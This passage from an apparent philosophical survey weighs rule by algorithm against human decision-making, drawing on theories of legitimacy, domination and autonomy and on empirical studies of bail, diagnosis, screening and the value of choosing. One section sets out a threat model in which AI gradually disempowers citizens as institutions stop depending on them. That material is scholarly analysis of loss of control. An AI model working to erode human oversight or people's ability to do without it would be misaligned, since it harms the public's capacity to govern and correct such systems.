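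Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so Volkov thinks the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument. One reply is that the people who install an algorithm still have obligations. If a minister owes citizens a reason for stopping their benefits, she still owes them one when a program makes the decision.

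### Power that does not have to answer

Critics can also draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could do so whenever he liked. Domination in this sense means being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life without having to answer for it.

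Suppose a program decides every claim at a benefits agency and no official can overrule it. The program is generous and makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. Halima, who is disabled, receives the right amount every month, but if her payments stopped, no official could restore them. On Pettit's view, she still has a complaint if her rent depends on a power she cannot challenge.

It is less clear who dominates her. A drought can ruin a farmer without dominating him, because it has no will, and the same may be true of the program. The most likely candidates are the people who can rewrite it. If parliament sets the program's rules in public and changes them when voters object, Halima is not at anyone's mercy, even though no official can make an exception for her. Republicans like Pettit have long preferred the rule of law to the discretion of officials, since a clerk who can make exceptions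 can also refuse them out of spite. So the lack of an override does not prove that she is dominated. But she would have a strong case if a supplier that nobody could question wrote the rules, or if the program had learned them from data and nobody could say what they were.

Having officials involved is no guarantee either. *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (Stamboliev, 2024) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a "self-learning" algorithm between 2013 and 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The results were highly discriminatory, and mistaken demands for money pushed thousands of carers into poverty. Many lost custody of their children. Officials reviewed the cases that the algorithm flagged, but for years parents could not get either the tax office or the courts to correct the mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary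 inquiry, but this was much too late for many of the families.

### Who holds the power, and how they use it

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks in *Automatic Authorities* what could justify this kind of power. His "automatic authorities" are computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The benefits program and search engines are examples.

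Lazar measures such power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people are subject to it. Automation can increase all three. A bank whose software disables a borrower's car after a missed payment has more power over him than one that has to send debt collectors. The head of Northpointe can influence thousands of court decisions by choosing which definition of fairness COMPAS uses.

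In Lazar's view, anyone's power over others is open to three objections, however well they use it. It can restrict individual freedom, it makes people unequal, and it conflicts with collective self-determination if it does not in some sense express the will of the people subject to it. Good results can outweigh these objections, but to answer them fully, power must meet three standards:

- **What:** it must serve justified ends.
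- **How:** it must follow proper procedures, which may include treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, letting them contest decisions and removing those who persistently misuse it.
- **Who:** the people exercising it must have the authority to do so.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the "who" question by asking why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, is entitled to set someone's bail conditions. Joe might choose the same conditions, but nobody has authorised him to do so.

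Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted phone apps to trace infected people's contacts. To work well on most phones, the apps had to use a protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not help the staff who traced contacts by hand. Lazar leaves open whether that was the right balance between privacy and public health. He objects that two companies made the choice for everybody, when the health authorities of democratic countries should have made it.

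In cases like this, the people who control the system hold the power. Lazar thinks a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. Such a system would have difficulty meeting the "who" standard, because no one the public had authorised would still control it.

Yet none of the three standards requires a person to make each decision. Lazar (2024) says in *Lecture I* that societies should not simply eliminate algorithmic governing power, since people with authority can use it properly. If parliament authorised Halima's benefits program, and claimants received clear reasons and had a real chance to appeal, the program might meet all three standards. Lazar condemns much of the existing power over people, especially online, but allows for machine decisions under public control.

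### Procedure and participation

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) gives stronger reasons for keeping people in charge of particular decisions. He proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognises many values, in which procedures matter as well as results, and participation is central to a good life and to morality. He opposes the view, which he thinks is common among AI scientists, that the right action is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. If that view were correct, there would be an excellent case for letting a machine rule if it predicted preferences well enough.

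Tasioulas thinks values such as justice and mercy may have no common measure, so a hard case may have several acceptable answers. Supporters of algorithms often complain of "noise", where different judges treat similar defendants differently. Tasioulas replies that some of this variation may be legitimate. A judge deciding bail has to predict whether the defendant will flee or reoffend, but may also have to consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the defendant's children.

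Tasioulas defends human judges even where there is one right answer. A patient with suspected cancer may care only about getting the most accurate diagnosis, whether from a doctor or a machine. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would be. Tasioulas says this loss includes reciprocity among fellow citizens, an ideal he considers central to the rule of law. Unlike a machine, a human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could one day stand trial herself.

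Tasioulas argues that political participation matters partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. A council that asked a program where to build a road might get a better road, but its residents would no longer be deciding the question together. This argument is stronger against letting machines make rules than against letting them apply rules. Citizens vote on who should write the rules for disability benefit, but apart from jury service they rarely help to decide individual cases. If a machine replaced the clerk who handled Halima's claim, her neighbours would have no less opportunity to participate than they have now.

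### Why institutions respond to people

Pettit, Lazar and Tasioulas say why governments ought to answer to citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues ask why governments do so in practice, and whether they will continue. They argue that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also because institutions need them, which is easier to overlook.

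States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and mostly obey the law without being forced. Governments had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. The economy also depends on people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy.

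AI could weaken this dependence step by step, even if no AI system seeks power. Firms replace workers with cheaper machines or lose business to competitors that do. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxing AI profits, so they have less to lose by neglecting citizens' education or ignoring their demands. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders. AI companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

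Elections might continue, and politicians could still pass laws but depend on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The British monarch is in a comparable position, since every act of Parliament needs royal assent but no monarch has refused it since 1708. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions may come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck. If they then cut it back, people could lose the ability to deliberate well, which would make handing over still more decisions look sensible.

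The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which is better evidence for Pettit's worry than for a prediction of poverty. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them, but it is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive when a state depends less on taxing its citizens. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, and the argument about AI is that states might need neither.

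The paper recommends that governments pass such a tax soon, while they still have reason to care about citizens. The money could support people who lost their jobs, but it would not make the state need them again. A government that relied on the tax for revenue would depend on AI much as Saudi Arabia's depends on oil.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, considers gradual disempowerment about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and aligned AI might handle hard problems better and even increase people's effective control over events. Much depends on whom the AI is aligned with, since a system that did what a government wanted would help citizens only to the extent that the government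 still had to listen to them.

Another question in the critique is whether people could deal with the problems as they appear, which depends on their noticing in time and still being able to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch off a system but have no workable way to do without it.

### One vote among millions

Most citizens already have almost no influence over public decisions. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A sceptic could say that people never had any control to lose to machines.

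Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control is always relative to a person or group and to some level of goals. The electorate may have a good deal of control over disability benefits even though one voter has almost none. Likewise, in the social choice theory that Moon and Boudreaux use, a majority can be a decisive coalition although no member can settle anything alone. Lazar's idea of equality requires only that each person have an equal opportunity to shape the terms on which people live together, not that each have much influence.

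According to Chin and colleagues, people need four things to stay in control. Suppose voters learn that the benefits agency's program refuses too many people with mental illness. First, they must be able to set a new goal for it. Second, they need a working control loop, in which they find out whom the program refuses, decide what to do and then intervene. Third, their means of intervening must be strong enough to overcome the obstacles, so a law that the supplier could evade by renaming a variable would not be enough. Fourth, the officials and suppliers who carry out the change must be working towards compatible goals. If any of these fails, the public may lose control without the program gaining it. Chin and colleagues stress that this can happen with AI far less capable than superintelligence, and that such risks have long existed.

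The definition also implies that voters are in control if they set the goals and reliably get what they want, even when machines make all the decisions in between. Tasioulas might resist this implication. Whether such an arrangement counts as self-government depends on whether governing means only getting the laws one wants or also taking part in making and applying them.

### Prices and rules also decide

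Another objection is that citizens already live with outcomes that no person decided in their particular case. Rising rents can force a family out of a city without any official judging that it should leave, and a pension office applies an age limit regardless of what the clerk thinks of the applicant. If these are acceptable, it is hard to see why a decision by an algorithm should be worse.

Part of the answer is that people can see and contest a written age limit, but may be unable to find out what a learned model counts against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people fill every level of a bureaucracy, so officials can use discretion, question instructions or refuse them. The answer is less convincing for markets, because a tenant can't appeal against a rent, and a landlord may choose to charge less but doesn't have to. Some defenders of self-government accept this and want democratic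 limits on markets too.

A simple program that applies a published rule is hardly different from the rule itself. Paying child benefit automatically after a birth doesn't threaten self-government, as long as parliament can change the amount and parents can get mistakes corrected. So the political argument applies mainly to systems that the public can't understand or change, and is compatible with plenty of automation elsewhere.

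### If voters choose the machine

The public might agree to let machines govern. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. He takes this as a sign of disillusionment with democracy, but defenders of machine government could take it as the beginning of a mandate. They could argue that if authority comes from the people, the people should be able to give it to a program as well as to a president.

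*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) considers government by automated authorities inevitable and potentially desirable, and proposes that citizens help write the principles that AI systems follow. This would give the systems a better claim to authority than principles chosen by a company would. *Democratic self government and the algocratic shortcut* is more sceptical. It extends the political philosopher Cristina Lafont's criticism of "shortcuts", which are arrangements that bypass citizens' equal part in making the decisions that govern them. It argues that algorithms diminish the role of people's voice in politics. A referendum would let citizens vote on the system itself, but not on the thousands of questions it then decided.

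Voters also hand thousands of questions to a parliament at every election, so the objection can't be to delegation alone. But members of parliament have to argue in public, and they lose their seats if enough voters disagree. A mandate for a machine would be comparable only if voters could question its decisions and vote it out. Mill held that freedom can't justify selling oneself into slavery, because the sale gives up that very freedom. A vote to be governed permanently by a machine has the same defect, and it would also bind people who were too young to take part.

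## The view that delegating to machines is compatible with autonomy

Unlike a vote to be governed by machines forever, most delegation covers something narrow, such as a person's investments or route to work, and can be reversed. Defenders of delegation hold that someone who delegates in this way may be governing her own life as fully as someone who makes every decision herself. They add that machines let some people do things they otherwise couldn't, and that people who live with a decision have reason to care whether it is right, no matter who or what makes it.

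### Choosing who decides

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended deference to others in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers, citing Dworkin, think freedom concerns particular acts while autonomy is a more general condition of a person. On this view, we can't tell much about whether someone is autonomous by counting the decisions she made this week.

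Dworkin understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept or try to change them. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, reduces his account to two conditions. A person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to her, as hypnosis would. Neither condition requires her to decide everything herself. Dworkin used the example of Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he can hear the Sirens. He loses his freedom to move, but he gets what he wanted on reflection. The same is true of a monk who wants the discipline of the monastery. Dworkin thought that if autonomy required more independence than this, it would conflict with loyalty, commitment and love, which all involve letting other people affect what one does.

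Suppose Tomasz lets a program invest his savings. He knows he panics when prices fall, compared the program with a human adviser before choosing it, and reviews the results every year. Dworkin's account gives no reason to think him less autonomous than a neighbour who picks his own shares. Prunkl's busy shopper, who asks a friend to buy her groceries, is in much the same position.

Vice argues that some cases meet both conditions and still fall short of autonomy. A common example in this debate is the philosopher Thomas Hill's "deferential wife", who is happy to serve her husband's wishes in everything. In a 2003 article, Andrea Westlund proposed distinguishing her from someone who defers autonomously by whether she can answer for her choices herself. A wife who is asked why she is moving to another city does so if she says that she trusts her husband's judgement about jobs and cares more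 about the marriage than about where they live, but not if every answer only repeats what he wants. The same question can be put to someone who relies on a program. Tomasz has an answer, though he may have no idea how the program picks shares. A woman who leaves her job on a program's recommendation has no answer of her own if she can only say that the program must have had its reasons.

Without machines, people would still rely on something other than fresh judgement. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses a distinction between first-order and second-order decisions from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A hiker at a fork makes a first-order decision when she takes the left path, and a second-order decision when she decides how to choose between paths. She might follow a rule, keep to her routine, pick a path for no reason or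 delegate the choice to a guide. People often choose such a strategy in advance to save effort later. A hiker who is not allowed to use a navigation app might follow the path with more footprints, which takes no more judgement than using the app.

Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that an institution that makes people choose when they would rather not may itself be paternalistic, because it overrides their own view of how to spend their time. He thinks whether people should choose depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. A single default pension contribution, for example, saves every employee the trouble of deciding, but it will be wrong for many of them if some have large debts and others are about to retire. A program that set a different default for each employee could make fewer errors at no extra trouble to them. The case for delegation under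 Sunstein's test therefore gets stronger as machines improve.

The test can count the pleasure of choosing, or what people learn from it, as benefits that reduce the cost of a decision. It accounts less easily for Mill's claim that a person who lets others choose her plan of life is worse off even if she doesn't mind and makes no errors. Anyone who accepts that claim will think Sunstein has left out one of the costs.

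*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) includes a principle of autonomy, building on a framework that Floridi and Cowls had developed with colleagues in *AI4People* (2018). They compared six sets of AI principles and found autonomy stated explicitly in four. They concluded that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take. People may delegate a decision when reasons such as efficacy outweigh the loss of control, but the delegation should remain "overridable in principle", as when a pilot switches off the autopilot. Floridi and Cowls call this "decide-to-delegate". They add that people must know how the AI would act in their place before they can properly decide whether to let it.

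The principle requires "humans" to decide what to delegate, but does not specify which humans. The court with the binding risk score could satisfy it, since officials chose to adopt the score, know how it works and can repeal the rule, even though the defendant had no choice in the matter. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the capacity to make or delegate decisions is unequal across society, and treat this as a matter of justice. The fact that a person chose who decides is a good defence of delegation in that person's own affairs, but an official who delegates decisions about other people needs a further justification.

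### Assistants in private life

Danaher's 2018 paper *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* covers only personal uses of AI, such as planning a trip or sorting out one's finances. Danaher starts from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 remark that civilisation advances by extending the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Whitehead compared thought to cavalry charges, which a general must save for decisive moments. By the same reasoning, an assistant that deals with trivial matters leaves its user more attention for important ones. Danaher had repeatedly given up budgeting because he found it so dull, but he saved more when his bank began sorting his spending automatically and suggesting savings. He accepts that such help may weaken the skills it replaces, but doubts that this matters for every skill.

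Danaher then tests assistants against Raz's three requirements for an autonomous choice. The first is that a person choose for reasons she can understand. Even if nobody can explain an assistant's recommendation, she can still understand her own reasons for following it, as Tomasz does. Danaher expects serious trouble only when she defers so automatically that she no longer has reasons. The second requirement is an adequate range of options. An assistant may help by reducing thousands of films or flats to a number she can compare, though Danaher notes that the evidence on whether too much choice paralyses people is mixed.

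Independence from manipulation is the hardest requirement to meet. The complexity scientist David Krakauer compares recommendation systems to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which made sailors forget that they wanted to go home. The legal scholar Karen Yeung adds that such systems can keep adjusting the options they present as they learn what works on a particular user. Danaher replies that nobody's preferences have ever been entirely of their own making, and that the Church once shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans more than technology companies do now. He also suggests that it is easier to hold someone responsible when a few well-known companies control the technology. His own example is less reassuring, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users in 2014, but this became a major scandal only in 2018, after the election the firm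 had worked on.

Danaher also relies on the fact that the assistants of his time mostly made suggestions, which people could accept or reject. An AI agent that books a flight or signs a contract removes that step. His defence still applies when users have thought about what to hand over, but they can no longer count on spotting a bad choice before the agent acts on it.

Danaher thinks the objection comes close to being one of principle in one kind of case. The philosopher Evan Selinger criticises apps that send affectionate messages to a user's partner. The value of such a message may lie in the sender thinking of his partner at that moment, which an app cannot do for him. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's present himself for a similar reason. Danaher accepts the point but notes that it covers only acts whose main value comes from being performed with immediate, conscious intention, which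 is rarely true of doing one's taxes.

### Doing more through a machine

Delegation can also extend a person's abilities. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and sets off. Inga remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. They conclude that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because it does the same job as Inga's memory. It matters to the argument that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also wrote the entries himself, because he believed them.

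If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto acts on his own beliefs when he follows the notebook. Nyholm applies the same idea to AI systems that pursue their users' goals. But Otto wrote his notebook, whereas an AI agent depends on training that a company chose and can change. If a publisher could rewrite the notebook while Otto slept, it would be much less plausible to call its contents his beliefs. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, among others, deny that even the original notebook is part of his mind, arguing that using a tool to think does not make the tool part of the thinking.

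Defenders of this view don't need to claim that tools can be part of the mind. Whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he can get to the museum with it and might not manage without it. Danaher borrows the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's distinction between what a person and a tool achieve together and what the person does. Someone with pen and paper can solve harder sums than she could in her head, but she does so through the easier task of writing down figures and following a procedure. Similarly, a driver with a navigation app can reach more places, but she exercises a different ability, noticing when the app is wrong rather than working out the route.

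The gain is clearest for some disabled people. In 2024 researchers led by a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could barely speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. An implant recorded signals from his brain as he tried to talk, and a computer turned them into words with up to 97.5 per cent accuracy, using language models to work out which words he most likely meant. The computer makes many small decisions about what he means, so he can argue with his doctors and talk to his family.

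Judith Heumann, a leader of the American disability rights movement, argued that independence means making one's own decisions, not doing everything physically alone. By this definition, a man who chooses his clothes is independent even if an assistant dresses him. Her argument supports using machines to carry out people's decisions more than using them to make those decisions. Many disabled people have lived under guardians who made decisions for them, for their own good. The United Nations disability convention of 2006 requires states to give disabled people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. A program that refused a disabled man the flat he wanted because it predicted he would be happier elsewhere would take the decision away from him, as those guardians did.

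The distinction between making and carrying out a decision is harder to apply when a patient can no longer express one. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores an AI agent as a proxy in advance care planning, where people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The proxy is usually a relative, but a 2006 review of 16 studies found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly only about 68 per cent of the time. An agent that had discussed the matter with the patient for years might do better, and so give her values more influence over her treatment, but she could not correct it if it was wrong.

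### The people who live with the results

Unlike Tomasz, who risks his own savings, a judge or doctor who insists on deciding may harm someone else through her mistakes. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2014 that someone who knows that another person's moral judgement is more reliable than her own ought to defer to it, because otherwise she increases the risk that she will wrong people. His argument concerns human advisers, but a defender of machine decisions can adapt it to cases where a machine really is more reliable.

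The best-known evidence on courts concerns arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a program on hundreds of thousands of bail cases. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, which the program predicted from age, current charge and past record. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56 per cent of those released then missed a court date.

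Comparing the program with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned cases more or less by chance. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour they knew, and had the program choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The program chose better than the stricter judges did. In a simulation covering all the cases, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. They also found that it could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

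This was a simulation, so no court followed the program's choices, and the figures show only that it predicted certain outcomes better. Tasioulas would point out that a judge may also care how jail affects the defendant's children, and Susienka would say that accuracy does not settle whether a court has treated someone with respect. Even so, 41.9 per cent is a large number of people to keep in jail for either reason.

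Microsoft researchers compared an AI system with doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or the system had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. The system was right in 80 per cent of cases, and in up to 85.5 per cent when the researchers set it up for maximum accuracy. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on a selection of the cases. They could not look anything up or ask a specialist, which made the task harder for them. The cases were also unusual, so the results are weak evidence of whether the system would order needless tests for a patient with a cold.

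A Swedish trial called MASAI tested AI in routine breast cancer screening on more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Most scans went to a single radiologist, who could also see the program's findings. Results reported in 2025 showed that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, while radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. Results from 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back, so the trial is good evidence for letting a program decide which scans get a second reader, but not for letting it make recall decisions.

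Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors check only the early renewals in each class of drug. The company reported that the program's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans 99.2 per cent of the time in 500 urgent-care cases. But a program that copied every mistake doctors make would score 100 per cent, so the figure does not show that the plans were correct. A study would have to track patients' outcomes to show that they do better when the machine decides.

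### Limits on what people may hand over

Most defenders of delegation accept that it is not always autonomous, and the obvious requirement for autonomous delegation is consent. Tomasz knew what he was handing over and why. Someone who presses "accept" on an update that lets an assistant spend her money has consented much less fully. Requiring people to know how the AI would act makes real consent demanding, though it need not require them to understand the program's code.

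People also need a reasonable alternative to letting a machine decide. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts a catch-22 in which a person must either let AI decide for the sake of a better life or keep her freedom at a significant disadvantage. If landlords consider only tenants whom a program has approved, an applicant who refuses to be assessed has nowhere to live. This kind of pressure is older than AI. *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* argues that patients have little practical choice but to defer to medical advice, and that this threatens their autonomy. It proposes ways to reduce the threat. That is a sensible response to machines too, because patients would not benefit from less knowledgeable doctors or less accurate programs.

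A third limit is that people should be able to take back a decision they have delegated. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* suggests letting users delegate the execution of a task while setting points at which the agent must ask for approval. The story of Odysseus is an objection to making every delegation revocable at every moment, since he would have drowned if the sailors had released him when he begged them to. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him for a year is similar. Both bind themselves for a limited time and for a reason they would still endorse afterwards. Reversibility matters most for arrangements that have no end date or that outlast the reason for making them.

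Mill's rule against selling oneself into slavery is the extreme version of this limit. He says society normally leaves a person alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. A slave makes no further choices that could provide such evidence. Mill also thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from milder commitments, except those about money. A contract that gave a program lifelong control over where someone lived and worked would fail by this standard, even if the program chose well.

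Dworkin acknowledged that a person might reflect on her life and sincerely want to be a slave, and that on his account she could be autonomous. Any objection to her slavery would then have to rest on some idea of what life is fitting for a person. Defenders of delegation who rely on Dworkin therefore cannot rule out permanent submission to a machine on grounds of autonomy alone. They need something like Mill's argument about future choices or Raz's ideal of authorship.

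### Forty extra errors

Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 treatment decisions a year. Its doctors get 120 wrong, and a machine would get 80 wrong. Assume for simplicity that the errors are equally serious and that the hospital must choose either the doctors or the machine. If it keeps its doctors in charge, 40 more patients a year get the wrong treatment.

Someone who believes in an absolute bar says that the hospital must keep the doctors even if the machine made no errors. Heyns took seriously a bar of this kind on machines that decide whom to kill. Few people would want one for choosing antibiotics, so an absolutist has to say which treatment decisions it covers, perhaps only those about ending life support. She might add that the hospital merely fails to prevent harm to the 40 patients, but this is not very persuasive, because the hospital's own doctors give them the wrong treatment under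 a procedure it chose knowing the figures.

A threshold view forbids machines from making decisions until the ban causes too much harm. Suppose the threshold is 50 extra errors per 1,000 decisions. A hospital would keep its doctors if they made 40 more errors than the machine, but switch to the machine if they made 51 more. Critics find it odd that one more error should matter so much, although speeding laws draw similar lines. A worse problem is deciding whether to count errors for each hospital or for the whole health service. If 100 hospitals each make 1,000 decisions and accept 40 extra errors, the total is 4,000. If the threshold is a total rather than a rate, each hospital might be right to keep its doctors even though the health service would be wrong to let them all do so.

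Those who treat human decision as a pro tanto reason have to compare the two goods. Let *v* be the value of having a person make one treatment decision, and *h* the harm of one wrong treatment. If both kinds of value simply add up, the hospital should keep its doctors only if

*1,000v > 40h*, or *v > 0.04h*.

A human decision would have to be worth more than 4 per cent of the harm of an error. Many patients might think it is if the typical error causes a rash that lasts a week. If the typical error causes death, hardly anyone would accept an extra 4 per cent chance of dying to have a doctor choose the treatment.

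Some philosophers reject adding up small losses across people. Scanlon imagines a technician in agony under television equipment while millions watch a football match, and says we should free him at once, however many viewers miss the game. By this reasoning, a small loss of respect for each of 1,000 patients, or any larger number, cannot outweigh one death. An opponent of machine decisions could answer that being denied recognition is not a small loss, but then she has to explain why so many people would accept it for a modest gain in safety.

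The figure of 40 also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the doctors and the machine would both be wrong about the same 50 patients. The doctors alone would then be wrong about another 70, and the machine alone about another 30. Switching to the machine spares the 70 but harms 30 people whom the doctors would have treated correctly. If no patient can tell in advance which group she belongs to, every patient has the same reason to prefer the machine. But if the 30 are mostly patients with a rare condition that the machine handles badly, they have a valid complaint even though the total number of errors is lower.

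So far the same patients bear the errors and receive whatever respect a human decision gives them, so the hospital could let each of them choose. If a woman prefers a 12 per cent risk with a doctor to an 8 per cent risk with a machine, she bears most of the extra risk herself, and Sunstein and Dworkin would both have reason to let her choose the doctor. Her claim is weaker if she has an infectious disease, because the wrong drug may leave her able to infect others who had no say.

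The balance changes more if the hospital keeps its doctors in charge for the sake of the doctors, who value using their own judgement. The 40 patients are then harmed for the sake of someone else's interest. On the pro tanto view, the doctors' interest still counts, but it is hard to see how it could justify serious harm to people who get nothing in return. A threshold should also be much lower here, perhaps close to zero. Only an absolute bar gives the same answer as before, and its defenders would have to explain why a patient should accept a worse treatment to protect her doctor's agency.

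If the hospital keeps its doctors because the public wants people to run public institutions, the policy protects the public's self-government, but the errors harm a few of its members. Voters can accept a risk they share, but they have less right to accept one they know will fall mainly on others, such as patients at a poor public hospital that most voters will never use.

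## Whether people value deciding apart from the result

The hospital that compares its doctors with a machine needs a figure for *v*, the value of having a person decide, but nobody can measure it directly. Economists have measured a related quantity, the amount of money people will give up to make a decision themselves. But people usually have practical reasons for wanting to decide. A man who won't let a broker pick his shares may think he will pick better ones, so his refusal doesn't show whether he values choosing for its own sake. To find out, researchers have to remove the practical reason, or measure it and subtract it.

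### The price of a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired each principal with an agent. Whoever held the right to decide chose between two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and paid for effort, which set the project's chance of success. The principal held the right at first and could delegate it by naming the least effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent had chosen at least that much, he got the right to decide. Otherwise, she kept it.

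At the level she named, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option was also a gamble with known odds and payoffs. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered her the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no project to pick, and asked what sum of money she would find just as good as each. Suppose she valued the lottery that matched keeping the decision at 100 points, and the one that matched giving it up at 117. Since she had treated the two as equal when one came with the decision, the decision itself must have been worth about 17 points to her. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched giving up the decision 16.7 per cent more than the other.

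Dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because the same person valued both lotteries. Overconfidence can't easily explain it either, because her chance of success depended on the effort she paid for, not on any skill she could overrate. But her decision also affected what the agent earned, so she may have been paying partly for power over someone else. Wanting such power would be a poor reason to let a judge keep the final say over defendants.

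*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) studied people's control over their own earnings. Before taking a quiz, each participant saw every question for fifteen seconds, along with the questions for an anonymous partner, and estimated how likely each of them was to answer correctly. She then made a series of bets, each time choosing whether to win $20 if she later got a certain question right or if her partner got a different one right. Her estimates were shown on the screen as she chose. If she bet on herself after giving herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 70 per cent, she was giving up $2 on average by her own estimates.

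Participants bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, whereas people with the same beliefs who cared only about money would have done so 56.4 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets. Owens and colleagues call this sacrifice the control premium.

Individual premiums varied widely around the average in Owens and colleagues' 2012 working paper. The most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of the participants would pay for control, and some would pay to avoid it. People also bet on themselves more often than they would have if they had cared only about money and judged their chances correctly. Overconfidence accounted for about two-thirds of these extra bets, more than the wish for control did. The bets are also quite different from what philosophers mean by deciding. Both partners took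 their quizzes whatever anyone chose, so people were paying to have their earnings depend on their own performance.

A later experiment comes closer to holding the outcome fixed. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, recruited 1,422 people online and offered them pairs of lotteries. The first lottery always gave a three-in-four chance of 1,600 points and otherwise 600. The second gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers adjusted over ten rounds until each participant liked both lotteries equally. They then asked what participants would pay to choose between those two lotteries themselves instead of letting a stranger, who received a fixed payment, choose for them. Because participants liked both lotteries equally, the stranger could not pick one they liked less.

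People paid 67 points on average, or about 5 per cent of what the lottery was worth. Again they differed widely:

| What people did | Share of participants | Average price, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | none |
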